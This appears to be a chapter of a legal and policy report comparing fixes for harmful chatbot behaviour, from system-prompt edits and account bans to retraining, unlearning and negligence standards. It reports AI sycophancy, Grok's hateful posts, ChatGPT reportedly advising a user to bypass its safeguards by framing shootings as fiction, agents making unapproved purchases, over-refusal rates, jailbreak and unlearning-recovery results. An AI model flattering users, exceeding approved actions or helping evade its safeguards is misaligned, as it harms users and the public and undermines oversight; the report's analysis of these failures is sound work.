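OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Its other automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Monday staff had edited the system prompt and begun restoring the earlier model.

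OpenAI has given no figure for how much the prompt edit helped. The effect would have been hard to measure because OpenAI had no test for flattery and changed the model itself a day later. The old prompt may also have made the flattery worse. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found wording that could have encouraged flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts. But in its fuller account, published four days after the return to the old model began, OpenAI attributed the problem to training, and it did not rely on the new prompt for long.

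### The Grok incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the opposite problem in May 2025, when a system prompt caused the fault. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated matters, such as business software, then received claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

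xAI said that the change broke its policies and had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had already had a warning. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February, after Grok suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

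The July incident involved two sets of instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally restored some retired xAI instructions. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

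Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. They blamed retired lines that told Grok to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging, which led it to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. xAI removed the retired code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. On 8 July it also deleted the line added over the holiday weekend, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Because xAI removed both sets of instructions, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

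In the same month, xAI changed the system prompt of its new model, Grok 4, because the model often searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, although nothing in the prompt had instructed it to. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a developer's note in the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." xAI also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, because a web search for its surname had turned up a "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) records that the company later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

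### What an edit can repair

A prompt edit can fully repair a fault that a prompt caused. When xAI deleted the May instruction, the repair did not depend on how well Grok follows its prompt. The edits to GPT-4o and Grok 4 added instructions to counter a tendency in the weights, so they worked only when the model followed them. The tendency remained in long conversations, under pressure from users and in any product with a different prompt. A prompt edit is a reasonable first response to such a fault, but it is weak evidence that the maker has solved the problem.

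Even a complete repair only returns the product to its earlier state. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's posts did not surprise him because developers initially train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. If three careless lines could lead the model to praise Hitler, another prompt might do the same. A claimant could reasonably argue that xAI should have made the model harder to steer that way.

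### What a court could check

A court would first need to know which instructions the model had when it caused the harm. xAI's published prompts would not have been enough in July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the published history, which xAI updated by hand, was missing the line about offending people. A useful record would automatically log the full text the model received in each conversation, including anything other software inserted, and the model's version.

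The maker should also be able to produce test results from before and after the edit, because a sensible instruction can backfire. In *SOCpilot* (2026), two models handled 200 computer security incidents with and without a written policy in the prompt. The policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved actions that needed approval, and enforcing the rules in ordinary software reduced the risk without reducing the number of tasks the models could handle. To test what a chatbot says, an expert could ask it the same questions many times under the old and new prompts. The tests should include long conversations and unrelated questions, and the maker should repeat them whenever it changes the model.

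Control over edits to the system prompt matters both to claims for past harm and to orders meant to prevent future harm. After the unapproved change in February 2025, xAI could foresee another, which would help anyone with a claim over the May posts. A judge writing an injunction might require a second person to approve each edit, and notice to the court before the maker removes the safety instruction. The order could also set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test. That would be better than prescribing the instruction's exact wording, which would stop the maker from improving it.

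The last check is whether a business customer can override the instruction. Some customers, like those using Anthropic's API, never receive edits to the app's prompt. OpenAI ranks its own system message above the customer's developer message, but the training that Guo and colleagues describe did little for conflicts between the two. On one internal test, the retrained model followed the system message over a conflicting user message 95% of the time, up from 84%. When the conflict was with a developer message, the rate stayed at 86%, so the model still followed the customer's instruction in about one conflict in seven. A provider that needs a rule to hold in every customer's product would have to check the replies itself, with an output classifier that the customer cannot switch off.

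## Rate limits, age checks, account bans and restricted access

Filters and system prompts change what a chatbot says, but a maker can also limit who uses it, how often and for how long. Such limits help when the text of a request doesn't show the danger, as when a security consultant and a criminal type the same thing. But most of them work only if the maker can tell users apart, and people can sign up for many chatbots with little more than an email address.

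### Limits on attempts and on time

The case for a rate limit starts from a simple formula. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

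1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for a filter that lets through 0.1% of attempts and for one that lets through a tenth as many.

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

An attacker with 1,000 attempts will probably beat a filter that fails about once in 1,000 attempts. The maker can cut that risk to 9.5% by making the filter ten times better or by holding the attacker to 100 attempts. Limiting attempts is usually much cheaper. But a rate limit only caps attempts per hour or per day. At ten attempts a day, an attacker with one account reaches 1,000 in 100 days, and an attacker with ten accounts reaches it in ten days.

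Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose one attacker in a thousand knows a trick that always works, and the rest know none. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but an attacker picked at random who tries 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, not the 63.2% the formula gives. Learning makes the formula's result too low, because people who see which wording the filter refused can adjust the next message, and a method that works once will often work again. An expert witness who put a measured bypass rate into the formula would have to show that the attempts in the case were close to independent, which they rarely are.

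A rate limit would not have helped the user who took too much painkiller, because he asked only once. Time limits are more relevant to the lonely user whose chatbot agreed with him for three months, since they reduce his exposure without anyone deciding which reply was harmful. But a limit of two hours a day would still have allowed him about 180 hours of conversation.

### Age checks

In October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November. As an interim step, it capped their chats at two hours a day and lowered the cap over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the service in other ways, such as making videos and stories with its characters. The company was facing several lawsuits over harm to minors, including one that Megan Garcia brought after her son's death.

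Excluding minors spares the maker from judging individual replies to them, but it takes the product away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly. It also protects only the minors whom the age check identifies as minors.

OpenAI chose a milder restriction for ChatGPT. Its age prediction software turns on extra protections for accounts that seem to belong to minors but lets the users keep chatting. In September 2025, the company also added parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. The parent may also receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of acute distress. These controls work only if the teenager agrees to the link, and the teenager can later undo it, though OpenAI then notifies the parent.

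An adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a minor can send a selfie to prove their age, so the accuracy of estimating age from faces matters too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs in 2024 and found that the average error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in its 2014 tests. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a program with an average error of 3.1 years and a cut-off of 18 would judge about 30% of 16-year-olds to be adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce that to about 1%, but would also turn away about 90% of 20-year-olds. That is tolerable if those adults can show an ID instead, but much less so if the selfie is the only check.

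These percentages are rough because errors for teenagers may differ from the average over all ages, and a selfie taken in poor light is a worse picture than a visa photograph. They also do not measure the accuracy of software that guesses age from conversation topics and hours of use. A court judging such a system would need to know what share of minors it treats as adults, measured on accounts whose owners' ages the maker had confirmed some other way.

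Age checks also do not address risks involving adult users. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, some Canadian proposals focused on keeping young people off chatbots. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that such restrictions do not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

### Vetted access

A maker can restrict an unusually dangerous ability to users it has checked. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking skill too risky for general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The restriction gave defenders about two months before Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on public sale, and gave Anthropic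 time to build the filters.

OpenAI does more of its vetting within a product that anyone can buy. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, people who do security work can verify their identity and get help that ChatGPT might refuse to unverified users. This reduces false refusals for the professionals whom filters obstruct most. It also deters some misuse, because verified users know that investigators could trace an attack back to their account. Requiring payment details deters misuse less strongly, but it is one argument for limiting features to paying users, as xAI did with Grok's image generation.

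The risk of misuse under vetted access rises as more users are approved, just as a filter is more likely to fail with repeated attempts. If each approved user independently had a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing a password to someone who would, the chance of at least one incident that year would be 9.5% with 100 users and 63.2% with 1,000. A maker that expands a programme should therefore expect to need more monitoring within it.

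A maker that can identify its users also has more options when a government intervenes. With reliable identity checks, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving customers the June export controls did not cover, instead of suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most serious known failure of an account ban came before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a later lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Staff reviewed the conversations and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself.

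OpenAI gave its account of the ban sixteen days later, in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). Its reviewers had considered a referral to the police but had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who open new accounts also missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. In the letter, OpenAI promises better detection but does not say how many returning users the system catches, a figure needed to judge whether a ban works.

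The victims' families say that she went on planning with the second account. The complaint quoted by Courthouse News calls the ban "the only step" OpenAI took. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If those reports are right, the model and its filters failed as well as the ban, because ChatGPT gave a returning user help that it should have refused to anyone.

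The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first civil claim in March, in the British Columbia Supreme Court (Fortune, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in California in April, and thirty people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting followed in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). By November a federal court in California had 41 cases.

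Most of the argument is about whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. This differs from a product maker's duty to warn its customers because the people at risk had no dealings with OpenAI. American courts do not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's violence, but they make exceptions for some special relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the same reasoning applies to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for Van Rootselaar.

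OpenAI responded in a motion filed on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the company also claims the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. The licensing argument reads the existing rule fairly, and a court may hesitate to extend that rule to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The free-speech argument seems weaker against this claim, since the families mainly complain that OpenAI stayed silent after its staff had read the messages.

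Accounts differ on what those staff concluded. Some plaintiffs say that two reviewers wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, while others say about a dozen did. The September complaints allege that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that this was false and that public relations played no part in such decisions.

The ban may help the families' case more than OpenAI's. It shows that OpenAI took a precaution, but also that people there had read the conversations and considered them dangerous enough to act on. A filter that silently blocks a message gives no one at the company that knowledge. A maker could therefore reduce its legal exposure by reviewing fewer accounts, unless the law also expects it to review them.

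O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI would report the same account to the police under its current rules, and the families will want to use that statement. Rule 407 excludes only changes that OpenAI made after the shooting, and the company had probably made some of its changes earlier, since the letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If so, the families could also ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. To prove causation, they would still have to show that a call to the police in 2025 would probably have prevented an attack in February 2026.

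The litigation is still at an early stage. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's September argument that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the chat logs secret, and she ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She also described ChatGPT's replies to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems as a central issue, so the cases will not be decided on the ban alone.

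### Court-ordered bans

A court can also order a ban to prevent future harm. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California judge to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. She said ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes an earlier ban that failed differently from the one in Tumbler Ridge. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a human reviewer restored it the next day.

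OpenAI had suspended the account again on 8 April, the day before Doe sued. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she sought more than a voluntary suspension, asking the judge to keep the man off every OpenAI product and to make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs. The order addressed the weakness of the first ban, which OpenAI had been free to reverse.

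A court order to cut off one named person's ChatGPT access raises a free-speech problem that an order to install a filter mostly avoids. The man whose access was at issue was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) agrees that the procedure raises serious free-speech concerns, but accepts that such an emergency order might be justifiable for someone who is dangerous and seriously ill. OpenAI could have closed the account on its own without raising any First Amendment issue.

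### When restricting access works better than filtering

Restricting access is a better fix than filtering when the danger depends more on the person than on the words. For example, a vetting team can check whether a security consultant has the network owner's permission. Age limits are also better where the harm builds up over months and falls mainly on an identifiable group. A classifier is better for the painkiller question, because anyone might ask it and the classifier can detect a wrong dose whoever is reading. An age check would not protect adults.

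A restriction also has to be hard to evade. A person whom Anthropic refused access to Mythos Preview could not easily get the same ability elsewhere. But a teenager who loses access to Character.AI can open another chatbot the same evening, and someone with a suitable computer can run a downloadable model that no company can switch off. These alternatives matter a good deal to a regulator trying to protect teenagers in general, but less to Character.AI's liability, because a maker is not normally liable for harm that a competitor's product causes a former customer.

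If a banned user opens a second account with the same company, the harm still comes from that company's product. A company that relies on bans should therefore test them as it would test a filter. It should ban testers deliberately, have them try to return, and count how many succeed. It could require stronger proof of identity for every new account, but this would burden millions of people to stop a few. Until the company recognises a returning user, the only protection left is how the model and its filters respond to everyone.

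## Retraining, unlearning and replacing the model

Retraining changes how a model responds to everyone, including a banned user with a new account and a business customer that never receives the maker's system prompt. The lonely user's lawyers would probably ask for retraining, too. But makers can change a model's weights in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

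### Teaching the model better replies

Refusal training includes suitable refusals among the ideal answers that a model learns from. A flat refusal is a better response to a request for a nerve agent than to a person in despair. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a newer method, "safe completions", which trains the model to help as far as it safely can, sometimes with only a partial answer.

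The best-documented example of retraining for distressed users is OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It replaced a version released seven weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers. The table shows how far undesired replies fell on two measures, and how often replies met OpenAI's standard in automated tests.

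| Subject | Fall in live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Fall found by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The live-traffic figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the self-harm figure includes the effect of other safeguards that the company introduced with the new model. The automated scores show the largest gains, but OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that merely made different mistakes would also score better.

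The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had said that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's rate (0.75 × 0.35), a total fall of about 74%. The clinicians found a fall of 39%. Both figures could be right, because the clinicians were judging unusually difficult conversations and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but a claimant would still have good reason to cite the 39% figure.

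A court would also need to know how often the retrained model still fails, which can't be calculated from a percentage reduction alone. If 10% of replies to someone with delusions were harmful before the update, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%. Over 300 replies, that person would receive about ten harmful ones instead of thirty.

Retraining for one fault can also affect unrelated behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 kinds of prohibited content. The new version did better on 12 and slightly worse on extremism (92.5%, down from 93.3%). On a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. That is a small drawback given the gains on prohibited content, but the user who took too much painkiller was hurt by a factual error, and nothing obvious in this update would have prevented another.

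### How long the improvement lasts

Trained behaviour can weaken within a single conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That selection makes the result more impressive, but OpenAI graded the conversations itself.

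OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in May 2026. The rate of safe replies in long conversations rose by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These are relative figures, so "50%" could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update combined new training with "safety summaries", a wrapper-level fix in which a separate model writes short notes on earlier conversations for ChatGPT to use when a serious risk appears. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make better use of these notes.

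An improvement can also fade when the maker releases its next model. GPT-5.1 Instant came out less than six weeks after the October update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse than the October model on tests of mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August one. Early measurements on live traffic suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

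Safety scores have both risen and fallen in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports standard self-harm scores of 83.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant and 93.6%, 88.4% and 87.8% for the three models that followed. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore (down from 86.7% to 70.3%) and sexual content (down from 85.7% to 80.6%). OpenAI released it anyway and relied on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from users, which made up for a fault that retraining had introduced. A judge who ordered a company to retrain a model would therefore need to name a test that later models must also pass.

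### Training against attacks

Ordinary refusal training prepares a model for straightforward requests. Adversarial training adds attempts to trick the model. OpenAI used such attempts to teach GPT-5-Mini which instructions to prioritize. For Astra, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write hostile prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, after the latest round of training, Astra refused 97.3% of attempts to get high-risk biology help in a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. In cybersecurity, the rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. OpenAI had told the automated attackers to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score low and the gap exaggerates the improvement. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, and Astra also did better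 against other unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several messages, so it had evidently learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

The effect on false refusals is mixed. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. In biology, though, it refused 2.2% of harmless test requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, compared with 1%.

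This work takes time and a lot of computing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which included classifiers and monitoring as well as training. One measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, or about 23 years on a single chip, excluding the computing that the attackers needed.

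### Making a model forget

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the material, without the expense of training a new one from scratch.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its error, or "loss", on that answer is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts them to increase it, so the correct answer becomes less likely. But −log p has no upper limit, and engineers who continue the process too long can damage abilities they meant to keep. Newer methods restrain the process, for instance by comparing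 the model with an unaltered copy or by rewarding a plausible alternative answer.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether four unlearning methods make information inaccessible. They trained a small model on the biographies of 200 invented authors, then used each method to make it forget two of them. On ordinary questions, the best method's model was almost indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on those two biographies. The researchers then had another model write and refine attacks, such as claiming that the question was for academic research. These attacks recovered the forgotten information 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

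These rates are probably somewhat too high. An AI judge decided whether each answer revealed the information, and a human check of ten answers found that it had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one real leak. The experiment also covered only 40 questions about invented people. Even so, the results are a strong reason to distrust a maker that tests unlearning only with ordinary questions.

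*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) finds that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information rather than delete it. The model's answers no longer reveal the information, but the researchers could still recover it from the intermediate layers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports better results from methods that restore the model's earlier behaviour on the unwanted material alone than from methods that only make the old answers less likely. In a controlled test, the restored models were about twice as close to a model that had never learned the material.

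Unlearning is not yet a solved problem, according to two recent surveys. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing the model alone cannot establish that information has been removed from a product that also has a memory or a search tool, or that it will stay removed after later updates. A maker could honestly tell a regulator that it had applied an unlearning method, but it would need much better evidence to say that the knowledge was gone.

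### Filtering the training data

Keeping knowledge out of a model is easier than removing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on data with text about dangerous biology removed. A keyword search that took little compute flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. For one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document in the main training phase, or 8.42% of documents. For another, they used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

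Filtering the training data took about a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The increase is this small only when the maker is about to train a new model anyway. To fix a model already on sale this way, the maker has to pay for the whole training run again.

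Filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safety methods had consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. In comparison models, the researchers tested "circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when they continued training on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a well-meaning customer could remove the safeguard by accident.

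However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded group could do far more. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped, but every defence they tested failed against further training combined with a supplied passage. Data filtering also suits dangerous facts better than behaviour such as flattery, which has no identifiable set of source documents that a maker could leave out. It would therefore have done little for the lonely user.

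### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Anyone who does this can leave out the maker's classifiers, replace its system prompt and ignore its rate limits. An account ban has no effect, because the user has no account. To work against such a user, a safeguard has to be in the weights, and even then the user can try to train it away.

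O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that once a model's weights are public, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. The maker can publish a safer version, but a person who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch. The most important safety decisions therefore come before release, when the maker chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the weights.

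A filter can still protect people who use a downloadable model through someone else's service. If a company runs the model behind a dosage chatbot, it can add an output classifier that its customers cannot switch off. A court could order that company to install one. The same order against the model's original maker would reach only services that the maker runs itself. An order to stop distributing the weights would prevent some new downloads but would not recover copies already downloaded.

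### Going back, or withdrawing the model

A maker can also replace a faulty model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The maker already knows how the old version behaves, but that version lacks whatever the model has learned since. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports that going back to a version from before the unwanted training also removed material the researchers wanted to keep. An earlier version also brings back its own faults, including any that the newer one had fixed.

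Withdrawing the model stops new harm through the maker's own service, but it also stops every legitimate use. The withdrawal can be temporary. In 2026 OpenAI paused access to an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, after noticing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. Staff wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. A pause like this is much less disruptive when the users are a company's own employees than when thousands of businesses depend on the model.

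Withdrawing or restricting a model leaves its weights intact, which some people consider an advantage. One practical reason to leave a model's values alone is that training aimed at one behaviour can shift others, as the GPT-5 update did. Another reason is concern for the model itself. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences affected by their replacement, a possibility it called speculative. If they do, training that overwrites a model's preferences might matter morally too. This is a reason to keep a copy of the old weights, but only a weak reason to keep offering a dangerous model to the public.

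### Comparing retraining with changes around the model

One set of tests comes close to a direct comparison between replacing a model and giving it a written policy. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on workplace tasks with many opportunities for mistakes, such as making an unapproved purchase, both with and without a policy on when to ask the user first. Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tasks without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%.

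The new model therefore did better without the instruction than the old one did with it. But for unauthorised purchases the two fixes worked about equally well. The policy cut Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's rate without it was 6.8%. Astra also differs from Sol in many ways besides its safety training. Nobody in these tests was trying to break the rules, so the results are little evidence of how the two kinds of fix would compare against a determined attacker.

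The published jailbreak results do not fill that gap, because they don't show how a filter and a retrained model would perform against the same attacks. Anthropic tested its classifiers with one set of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra's training with another, with production filters switched off. Comparing the percentages can be badly misleading. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for it in mid-2026. OpenAI tested the model without filters, using prompts designed to beat models like it, while FAR.AI used different attacks.

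The table leaves out percentages wherever the tests behind them differ.

| | Wrapper-level fix | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for a prompt edit, days or weeks for a new classifier | Usually weeks, and longer for a new model trained on filtered data |
| Bypass rate | No fair comparison from the jailbreak tests; in the workplace tests, a written policy cut Sol's unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% | No fair comparison from the jailbreak tests; in the workplace tests, Astra's rate without the policy was 3.4% |
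| False refusals | The maker can adjust a classifier's threshold at once, but specialists may suffer badly | They can fall overall and rise in one field, as with Astra and biology |
| Regressions | A filter leaves the replies it passes unchanged; a prompt edit can backfire | Unrelated behaviour can get worse, as factual accuracy did in October 2025 |
| Durability | Lasts until someone removes it, and does not bind people who download the weights | Stays with the weights, but can weaken in long conversations, in the next model or after further training |
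| Outside testing | Testers can attack the product, but the maker can change the fix overnight | Testers need access to the bare model to separate its behaviour from the filters' |

Outside testers with an ordinary account can see that an attack failed, but not which part of the product stopped it. OpenAI told four private testing companies which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each attempt, and asked them to submit records of their attacks so that staff could reproduce them. A court's expert would need similar access to decide whether a maker had corrected the model or only filtered its output. The difference matters most if the maker might later sell the model without the filter.

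## Negligence and defect claims: when a filter is a reasonable design

In suits for damages, American courts ask whether the maker took reasonable precautions and whether a safer design was practicable. Either a filter or a retrained model can meet that standard, so the plaintiff does not usually have to show that the maker should have changed the model's weights. The maker may owe no more than a filter, and may be liable for leaving one out. The outcome depends on what the filter would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

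### Weighing cost against harm

The best-known formula for negligence comes from a case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

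B < P × L.

P × L is the expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same situation occurred many times. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the burden of a precaution is best compared with the expected loss it would prevent. If the maker already has one safeguard, the benefit of a second is only the additional harm it would prevent.

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot whose dangerous replies would cause an expected loss of $50 million if the company did nothing. An output classifier would cost $5 million and prevent 95% of that loss, or $47.5 million, so the company would be negligent to leave it out. Retraining the model as well would cost another $10 million and halve the remaining $2.5 million loss, saving only $1.25 million. Under the Hand formula, the company would not be negligent if it added the classifier but didn't retrain the model.

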